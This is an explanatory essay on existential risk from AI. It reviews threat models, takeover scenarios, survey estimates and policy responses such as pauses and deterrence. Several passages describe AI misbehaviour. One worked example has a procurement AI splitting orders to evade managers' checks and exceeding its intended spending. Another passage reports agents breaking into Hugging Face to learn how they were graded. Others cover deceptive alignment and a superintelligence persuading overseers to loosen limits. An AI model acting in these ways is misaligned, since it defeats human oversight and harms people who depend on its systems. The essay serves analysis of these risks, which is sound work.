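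Yudkowsky and Soares compare the difficulty of alignment to that of building space probes, running nuclear reactors and defending computers, where small mistakes can have serious consequences. Kraus replies that comparisons can favour either side. For example, nuclear weapons descend from explosives designed to kill, whereas today's AI descends mostly from harmless chat assistants. His main reason for optimism is that AI systems could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI able to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system clever enough to have useful ideas but safe enough not to kill anyone.

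Kraus points out that people could make each obstacle to a takeover in the book's story about Sable harder to overcome. Cheap, fast models could read everything a stronger system writes, and laboratories could tighten their security. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to collude and exclude people, but Kraus thinks developers may not need perfect alignment to prevent that.

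Carlsmith's list has no separate premise about what happens beforehand, though this affects most of the premises. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis as soon as its training ends, yet its developers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus found this combination implausible. The proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 provides a partial check. By then AI companies were publishing risk reports and outside evaluators were reviewing them, so Kraus was right that society would not ignore the arrival of such systems. But METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so people were paying attention but were not well protected.

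### From hazard to harm

Engineers who study accidents often trace a possible source of harm to the damage it could cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies this method to six risks, from biological weapons to wars that an AI race might provoke. The analyst names a hazard, an event that releases it and a consequence, then draws the steps between them and marks where people could intervene. Chin avoids the term "threat modelling" because in computer security it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none.

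Before drawing the steps, the analyst describes the risk on seven dimensions:

- intent, or whether anyone means to cause harm
- competency, or whether the harm comes from a system's abilities or its failures
- entity, or whether people, AI or both cause it
- polarity, or whether one agent is involved or many
- linearity, or whether causes follow one another in a line or feed back on themselves
- reach, or whether the harm spreads to people outside the activity
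- order, or whether it is a direct effect or a later result of one

In Chin's example of a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it makes biological weapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The steps come from a work of fiction, and Chin admits that some readers will find them unrealistic. Nearly all the suggested defences come before the hazard exists. One is to halt development when AI gets close to dangerous levels of automated research.

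The example gives little detail where sceptics have most of their doubts. Chin has a superintelligence make the weapons and drones but doesn't explain how it gets laboratories or factories, or why nobody stops it. Chin also seems to mislabel the harm as internalised, a term the paper reserves for harm that falls mainly on those directly involved. Human extinction would kill billions of people who had nothing to do with AI, so an analyst who relied on the label might neglect protections for outsiders.

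In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give more attention to the steps in between. They begin with five features of a system as people actually use it: capability, autonomy (how far it can act without approval), access (what it can affect), persistence (how long its activity continues) and strategic competence (skill at anticipating and adapting to opposition). A system can be dangerous without having all five. One with no autonomy could still help a murderer, and one with little persistence could do permanent damage in a single brief action. The analyst then works through the barriers that would have to fail: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and finally preservation or recovery.

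### One case from start to finish

Suppose a cloud-computing company puts an AI system in charge of buying electricity and hardware for its data centres. The system is better at forecasting prices and negotiating than any team the company could hire (capability). It can sign contracts worth up to $10 million without approval (autonomy) and can use the company's money and email (access). It runs for years and keeps notes (persistence). It learns that managers question large orders, so it splits them into small ones (strategic competence).

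Alignment fails because the company wanted reliable computing at a reasonable cost, but training rewarded only the amount of computing completed. Evaluation fails because the company tested the system for six weeks in a simulated market that never ran short of power. Containment fails because the $10 million limit applies to each contract and not to the total, so the system gradually buys up most of the spare electricity in several countries. Governance fails because regulators supervise the power companies but not their customers.

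Then a heatwave leaves too little power for both the data centres and the public. The company wants to pause the system, but banks and hospitals run on its computers and nobody is sure what a pause would do to them. Managers argue for two days while people die in the blackouts. Intervention comes too late for those people, but grid operators still have manual controls and restore supplies within a month.

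The result is a disaster rather than an existential catastrophe because the last barrier held. To argue that it could have been existential, an analyst would need to explain why people could never have recovered. The exercise also reveals a simple defence: a limit on total spending would have stopped the sequence early. It can also show that seemingly separate barriers share a weakness. If the company had used copies of the same AI to test the system, watch its contracts and advise the managers, one fault could have defeated all three barriers.

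Sienicki and Sienicki provide a formula for the overall risk but no numbers to put in it:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is an existential outcome, defined here as extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment. C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding E if C happens. If C has a 10% chance and Q is 80%, catastrophes contribute 2% to the chance of E. A 3% chance of losing control gradually, without such a catastrophe, would bring the total to 5%.

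Improving safety can lower Q. Suppose that new safeguards cut the chance of C from 10% to 4%, but mostly by preventing disasters from which people would have recovered. Q might then fall from 80% to 60%. The contribution from catastrophes would still drop from 2% to 1.6%, so judging the safeguards by Q alone would wrongly suggest that they had made things worse.

### Types of cause

Threats of the same type may need similar defences. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by whether people use AI to do harm (misuse), an AI pursues the wrong goals (misalignment), or harm emerges from how AI interacts with society (systemic risk). In the data-centre case, the wrong goal was misalignment and the hospitals' dependence was a systemic risk. Such mixtures are common. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit a single category.

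An earlier typology, by alignment researchers at DeepMind in 2022, covered only misaligned AI. It classified published threat models by what causes the bad aims and how those aims lead to catastrophe. The cause could be a flawed reward, like the one that taught a program to put a bucket over its head, or a wrong goal learned from a sound reward, as with the program that hoarded keys. Either could lead to catastrophe through power-seeking or bad interactions between many systems.

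The accompanying *Threat Model Literature Review* is now mainly interesting as a record of what researchers expected. It criticised Carlsmith for not explaining how developers would come to build the dangerous systems he described, which made it hard to turn his argument into experiments. Ajeya Cotra's model was more specific. She assumed that companies would race, that training on varied tasks with human feedback would produce an AI able to do science, and that companies would take only basic precautions. The AI would work out that it was in training, behave well because its evaluators rewarded that, and seek power once human control weakened.

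The DeepMind team also noted, about a different model, that there was little evidence of power-seeking in real systems. There is more now. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how they were being graded. This fits the middle of Cotra's story better than its end, because the agents were after a good grade, which is very different from trying to rule.

### Sudden, accumulative and gradual losses

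The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh classifies existential risks from AI by how they unfold. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, typically a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as fraud, propaganda, job losses and attacks on infrastructure. Society could survive each one, but together they weaken it until an otherwise manageable shock causes an irreversible collapse. In the same way, a hospital that gives up its paper records, spare generator and experienced staff over several years might close because of a power cut it could once have coped with.

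Chin cites the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a precedent. One large sale and the reactions of automated trading programs wiped almost $1 trillion off American shares in under half an hour. The crash was sudden, but it depended on traders having handed more and more decisions to machines over several years. The example still leaves a large gap in the argument, because prices recovered the same day.

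In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over institutions without a final shock. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI does the work, fights the wars and produces most of the culture, that dependence weakens, and institutions can serve people less and less even if no AI system tries to seize power. Losses in one area also worsen losses in others. For example, people with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to vote for a fairer share.

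This argument is weakest in its claim that the loss of control would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people delegate decisions all the time without losing the ability to take them back. Citizens who still had votes, property and AI advisers of their own might notice the drift and reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would, since each step would look sensible to whoever took it. Nobody has identified a point at which the process would become irreversible, so the theory is hard to test, and people might pass such a point without noticing.

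Sudden and gradual losses can also look identical for years. A hostile superintelligence that chose to wait would want people to hand over their work and decisions, which is also what happens in Kulveit's story. Someone who saw only the handover couldn't tell which kind of threat it was.

### How bad is catastrophic?

Writers who classify the threat by severity set very different thresholds. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. For Chin, several million deaths are enough. Two writers with the same expectations about the future could therefore give very different probabilities of a "catastrophe".

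Some outcomes can't be measured by the number of deaths. Grey and Segerie mention a world in which everybody is safe and comfortable but has lost any sense of purpose, because machines do everything better.

### Why the risk grows with capability

All these types leave out how the danger changes as AI improves. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect the danger to rise. An AI that can do more reasoning out of sight is more likely to develop seriously wrong aims without anyone noticing. People will also give a more useful AI more work and more freedom, and check it less. And a more capable AI is more likely to succeed if it tries to escape or take power.

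These effects multiply. If a new generation of AI were twice as likely to be misaligned, had three times as many opportunities to do harm and were four times as likely to succeed, the risk would be 24 times as high, although no single factor had risen more than fourfold.

Redwood Research roughly estimates the danger from AI whose developers make no special effort against hidden misalignment. It considers the danger about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover if the AI triples the speed of AI research, 5% if it makes research ten times faster, and 25% if it can do all the research without people. METR estimates that AI might have been doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic in November 2026, which would be slightly below Redwood's threefold level if the two measures are comparable.

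The figures are guesses, and they depend on details such as whether people can still read a model's reasoning. But they suggest that serious misalignment could become plausible some time before the total risk is high, which would give developers a chance to study it in systems that are still too weak to do much harm.

### AI 2027

Two of Carlsmith's more pessimistic reviewers, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, later published a scenario called *AI 2027* with three co-authors in April 2025. It describes the next few years almost month by month. A fictional American company uses AI to automate first its programming and then its research, and has a superintelligence within about a year. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and its misaligned AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a small group of people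 with enormous power.

The scenario is meant to replace vague talk about superintelligence with something concrete enough to criticise, and it invites others to write rival scenarios. A writer who has to describe every month can't skip the steps that are hard to explain. If an AI takes over a factory, the writer has to explain how the factory came to be built, and a reader who knows about factories can challenge the explanation.

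The title led many readers to think the authors were sure about the year. Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and it had moved to around 2030 by late 2025. A model the group released that December put the full automation of programming about three years later than its previous model had. In 2026 the group moved its dates earlier as AI coding improved.

These revisions concern speed and hardly affect the rest of the story. An AI that automates research could turn out to be misaligned or safe, whether it does so on schedule in 2027 or in 2031. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss the whole scenario because a date slipped, or to believe the ending because an early prediction came true.

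Any such story is a poor estimate of risk. Added detail makes it more convincing but less probable, which is the conjunction fallacy again. The writer must also choose one path wherever events could go more than one way, and readers can't tell from the text whether that path was nearly certain or only as likely as the alternative. The two endings of *AI 2027*, for example, aren't necessarily equally likely.

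### When the system outclasses its analysts

These methods differ widely in how well they work against a system that thinks much better than the people using them. Pathway diagrams and scenarios work least well, because both rely on the analyst to think of the route. If Vingean uncertainty applies, a superintelligence would probably take a route that isn't on the diagram, so blocking all the routes on it might achieve little. Against a system that thinks only slightly better than people, the same diagram could be very useful, since the system might have few routes beyond those shown.

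Premise 5 in Carlsmith's list holds up better because it doesn't specify a route. Judging it still requires some idea of the system's aims and strength.

Barrier analysis works better for early barriers than for late ones. The early barriers depend on people's decisions about what to build, which tests to require and what access to grant, and analysts can study how people make such decisions. Once a superintelligence is running, every later barrier has to hold against its attempts to get past. The spending limit in the data-centre case would work well against a system that only follows its incentives, but a superintelligence might persuade a manager to raise the limit.

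Accounts of gradual disempowerment remain more useful because they are mostly about human institutions. Scales of severity do too, since extinction means the same thing whatever causes it. Classifications by cause are less reliable because a patient enough system could make its own plan look like a social trend.

The long chains also get shorter in the extreme case, where some steps become certain. If a misaligned superintelligence would certainly seek power and win, premises 4 and 5 rise to 100%, and Carlsmith's other figures give a total of about 20%. The remaining dispute is then mostly about premise 3, how hard it is to build a system that won't turn on people. The frameworks can show how much the total depends on that difficulty, but measuring it takes experiments on real systems.

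## Estimating the risk and deciding under deep uncertainty

No experiment has yet settled how hard it is to build a superintelligence that won't turn on people. Governments and companies have to make decisions anyway, so they ask informed people to estimate the risk. The estimates range from less than one in a million to near certainty, and much of the spread depends on who answers and exactly what they are asked.

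### Surveys and tournaments

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on the method. In 2023, 2,778 researchers replied, roughly 15% of those invited. The organisers asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is so far above the median because a minority gave very high answers.

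Other respondents got a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment that happens because people can't control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the wider question. The two medians can't both be right, because every catastrophe that fits the narrower question also fits the wider one. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in 1982.

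The choice of respondents matters even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the first question, three times the researchers' figure. People who go to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. The Harvard survey also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, had respondents pick a range instead of giving any number they chose, and took place more than two years later, when AI was much more capable.

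In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of AI safety specialists gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos by leading supporters of those ideas, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

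Forecasting tournaments try to do better by recruiting people with good records and making them explain their answers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate on short-term questions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduces the results. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed these estimates.

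The Forecasting Research Institute then asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to work together on finding out why. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap. When they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, their estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be.

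The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent figures on catastrophe come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 and defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These percentages aren't comparable with the ones for existential catastrophe, because the definition excludes a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody but includes an AI-driven war that killed enough people, even if humanity recovered. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 35% from members of the public.

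Anyone who wants a single figure from the panel also needs the probability that progress will be rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panelists would later choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Someone sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. According to a commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after criticism, in which titotal seems to have played an important part.

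Other surveys measure views on policy or tolerance for risk instead of estimates of probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a September 2026 survey by the American security think tank IST, found that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, supported that survey. These answers may be more useful to a government than a percentage, but they mix beliefs about the danger with opinions about how much danger is acceptable.

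### The September statements

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts, one of which drew 24 million views within two days. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that executives express more fear in private than in the press.

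Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed with the concern and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. He also considered the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams. These views are compatible if he expects much more capable models soon. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. Christiano had worried about AI for years, so his view of the timing may be more informative than the worry itself.

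*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50%, without a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming governments don't regulate AI and developers don't agree to slow down. Someone who accepted Williams's estimate, and saw an even chance of regulation or a slowdown that would cut the risk to 10%, would put the overall risk at 40%.

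These people know more than most about unreleased models and company precautions. They are also a very biased sample, since a researcher who thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to resign over it and would get much less attention for saying so. Their statements are good evidence that some people inside the companies are seriously concerned, but not of what the typical employee believes. Knowing how to train a model also doesn't make someone an expert on whether governments would contain a dangerous one.

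### Which links divide people

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether public arguments about AI are clashes of values, as they often seem to be, with one side caring about safety and the other about progress. They used several language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, then sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. Koçak and colleagues then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met, and looked for the premises on which they contradicted each other.

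On existential risk, 40.1% of the basic disagreements concerned causes and 25.7% concerned forecasts. Another 19.0% concerned present facts, although these made up 38.6% of the premises. Only 11.1% concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether a world full of friendly AI systems could recover from a disaster.

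Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible near-term route to superintelligence, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate or a process that goes beyond what they can foresee.

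The result is encouraging because people can test claims about causes, and forecasts eventually come true or fail. But podcast guests may leave their values unspoken, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements from the rest of what guests said. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no problem with 196, but they did not check the later comparison between speakers. The percentages also count every disagreement equally, so ten disagreements about forecasts that hardly affect the risk would outnumber one about a value that determines what people would do about it.

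### A probability with no track record

When a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, we can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days with that forecast. We can't check a 5% chance of takeover by a superintelligence this way, because we have no observed cases to count. We also can't rely on betting odds to estimate the chance that everyone will die, because nobody could collect on that bet.

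A probability estimate can still describe how confident someone is. Someone who puts the risk of a takeover at 5% should find it as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn where five of the 100 balls are red. If they would be far more frightened of the draw, given the same consequences, then they don't believe the risk is 5%. This comparison makes the estimate meaningful and consistent with the person's other judgements, but gives us no reason to trust it.

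Waiting wouldn't help much either. Suppose you think the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% are equally likely to be the right estimate. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, your confidence in the sceptics should rise only from 50% to about 56%, even though the estimates differ by a factor of about 170. The change is small because both groups thought that outcome likely, with the concerned group giving it 80% and the sceptics 99.88%.

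Short-term questions provide some evidence about forecasters' judgement. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. But the institute later found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their long-term estimates of risk, and predicting how fast AI improves doesn't guarantee being right about whether it will kill people.

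### When the argument may be wrong

Very low estimates have a particular problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg described in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), written after a public debate about whether a particle collider might destroy the earth. An argument that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance gives the probability only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

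P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it isn't. Suppose somebody argues that the chance of a takeover is one in a million. You think there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that in that case the chance of a takeover is 5%. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

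or about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the original estimate. A cleverer argument for one in a billion would change almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the second term. To get a much lower figure, you would need to be surer that the argument is sound, for instance because independent teams reached the same result by different methods.

Experts make serious mistakes in such calculations. In 1954, the designers of the hydrogen bomb used in the American Castle Bravo test expected an explosion of about six megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

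Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% for Carlsmith's premises shows how much this can matter. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that his reasoning was badly wrong, and the risk in that case were 5%, the total would be at least 0.005%, or 250 times his estimate. He may already have allowed for some error, and both figures are tiny compared with most of the others.

The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies that catastrophe is 99% likely, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81%. The risk if the argument is unsound is the hardest number to estimate. A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't create a danger, and people whose best argument has just failed usually have only a vague idea of what to believe instead.

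### A range instead of a number

Someone who has no good reason to prefer an estimate of 1% to one of 10% can use an imprecise probability, which is a set of probabilities, usually a range, that the person considers reasonable given the evidence. For example, they might assign a 50% probability of heads to a coin that has landed heads half the time in 10,000 tosses, but a range of 10% to 90% to a coin of unknown bias.

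Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a safety programme would cut its probability by a tenth. If the probability is p, the programme is worth 1,000 × p × 0.1 = 100p units. The adversarial collaboration's range for p, 0.12% to 20%, makes the programme worth between 0.12 and 20 units. A programme that costs 0.1 units is therefore worth buying at any probability in the range, and one that costs 30 units is too expensive even at the top of it. At a cost of 5 units, the decision depends on where in the range the probability falls. This seems to describe the present position accurately, and it shows that people can agree on cheap precautions without agreeing on the risk.

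But people still have to decide about the programme that costs 5 units. The philosopher Adam Elga raised a sharper difficulty in 2010. Imagine two bets on whether the great powers will sign an AI treaty by 2030. The first pays $15 if they do and costs $10 if they don't. The second pays $15 if they don't and costs $10 if they do. Anyone who takes both is certain to win $5. But someone who puts the probability of a treaty anywhere from 10% to 80% could reasonably refuse each bet when it is offered, because each loses money on average at one end of that range. They would then miss a guaranteed profit. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that such a person should consider both bets together, though real decisions don't always arrive together.

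A very wide range of probabilities can also be useless. If someone starts by allowing every probability from 0% to 100%, ordinary evidence may never narrow the range.

### Three rules, three answers

People who agree about the risk may still disagree about what to do, because they use different decision rules. The table below uses invented scores from 0 to 100 to show how well three policies would turn out in three possible worlds.

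| Policy | AI is safe by default | AI is safe if people take longer | Nobody can make it safe for decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Slow down | 90 | 80 | 5 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 50 |

For each option, the expected-value rule multiplies the score in each world by that world's probability and adds up the results. With probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, full speed scores 91.6, slowing down 87.5 and halting 50. With 20%, 20% and 60%, the scores are 24, 37 and 50, so halting scores highest. The rule uses all the available information, but its answer is only as reliable as the probabilities.

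Enormous stakes can dominate an expected-value calculation. If the future could hold the 10^58 simulated lives that Bostrom calculated, reducing the probability of extinction by 10^-40 would save 10^18 lives on average, far more than everyone alive. By this reasoning, a stranger who promised such a reduction could demand almost any sacrifice. Some philosophers respond by ignoring probabilities below some threshold, but nobody has a convincing reason for choosing one threshold over another.

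This objection has little force against the surveys, because 1% or 10% isn't a tiny chance. A 1% risk of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future lives. But the same arithmetic can also support building superintelligence sooner. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could immediately prevent nearly all of those deaths, and we counted only people alive today, a year's delay would be worth it only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

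A precautionary rule gives priority to avoiding the worst outcome. A strict version would mean halting AI, since that policy's lowest score is 50. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strict precaution can rule out every option, because doing nothing also has dangers. Halting AI might leave people without a cure for the next plague, or leave a less careful country in the lead. Supporters can answer that precaution should apply to irreversible losses first, and that people can end a pause but can't undo extinction. That answer is strong if the pause can end, but weaker if enforcing it requires a permanent worldwide police power.

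A robust policy does tolerably well in many different worlds, even if it isn't the best in any of them. One way to find such a policy is to compare how far each one could fall short of the best policy available in the same world. Full speed could fall short by 60 points (in the middle world), halting by 50, and slowing down by 45, so this method favors slowing down. It needs no probabilities, but the result depends on which worlds people thought to include. Slowing down also scores only 5 in the worst world, which people who expect that world will reasonably find intolerable.

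### Forbid it until someone shows it is safe

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops the development of superintelligence. It would put large collections of AI chips under supervision, ban research that makes AI training more efficient, and allow force as a last resort against a country that refused. In their book, they suggest supervising anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024, since nobody knows where a safe limit lies.

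Their case depends on the claim that whoever builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will almost certainly lose control of it, and everybody will die. If that is true, no country can win the race, and none would gain anything by cheating. Someone who puts the danger at 5% may worry more about a rival cheating than about losing control.

The greatest practical objection to a ban is that it must hold everywhere for a long time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's response to calls for a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert says that agreement could be even harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. If algorithms needed only a third as much computation each year as the year before, eight chips could do after five years what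 took more than 1,900 at the start. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but research is much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre.

### Threaten to sabotage it

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that governments will compete. They argue that no great power would let a rival use a superintelligence to gain control of the world, or lose control of one. Each would sabotage the other's project before either could happen, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by physical attack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want governments to make the threat of sabotage explicit so that nobody tries for sole control. They also propose keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and strengthening domestic chip production.

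Deterrence of this kind works only if superintelligence would be decisive and rivals could detect its development in time to act. The second condition seems weaker, because a breakthrough in training may leave no visible sign, unlike a missile silo that satellites can photograph. In an intelligence explosion, governments might have only weeks to confirm a report and agree on a response.

Mistakes would be dangerous too. If each of five large projects had a 1% chance a year of alarming a rival into an unjustified attack, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 39%. And if a superintelligence turned out to be merely a very useful technology, governments would have risked a war to stop a rival from gaining something like an industrial advantage.

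### Slow it down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that slower gains in capability could allow another year or two for alignment research and testing. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make it possible for everyone to slow down.

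Competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about where self-improving AI is likely to lead, and analyses the choice between starting recursive self-improvement and holding back when another party faces the same choice. In a simple made-up version, expected harm takes 10 points from each company if one starts and 15 if both do. Being ahead adds 8 points and falling behind subtracts 12. If its rival starts, a company gets −15 by starting and −22 by waiting. If its rival waits, it gets −2 by starting and 0 by waiting. Each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so a way to check on rivals could be enough to keep both waiting.

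Amodei's case assumes that the extra time will make the next systems safer, which requires lessons from weaker systems to carry over to stronger ones. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, objects that nobody knows how productive safety research is. He considers proposals that combine a monthly limit on risk with a limit on delay. In one example, development would take 18 months at full speed and can be delayed by at most 12 more. The final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without better safety knowledge, so research must halve the danger almost six times in 30 months, or about once every five months. If each halving took eight months, no schedule could meet both limits.

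Even a limit that sounds strict may permit a lot of risk. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has suggested 1% a month as an example of a cap on the existential risk from each leading company. A company that ran that risk for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe. The same group estimated that a delay by Anthropic alone would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This suggests that the announcement matters mainly if other companies follow, though it is only a weak argument against pacing by the whole industry.

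### Strengthen everything else

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will determine when the effects arrive. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

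Much of the spending on resilience would be worthwhile even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, which is not true of the other proposals. Hospitals that can work without their computers are better prepared for criminals, power cuts and faulty software as well as for hostile machines. Resilience also needs no agreement with China. For people who accept a range of probabilities, these cheap precautions are justified at every point in the range.

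The proposal depends on slow institutions still controlling how much power AI gets. Hospitals and courts adopt new technology cautiously, but an AI that stole money and secretly hired people wouldn't have to wait for them. Spare generators and paper records might keep a country going after an accident but do little against an opponent that had planned for them. Kapoor and Narayanan have already overestimated AI companies' caution, so relying on institutions to reform in time may be the most optimistic part of the plan.
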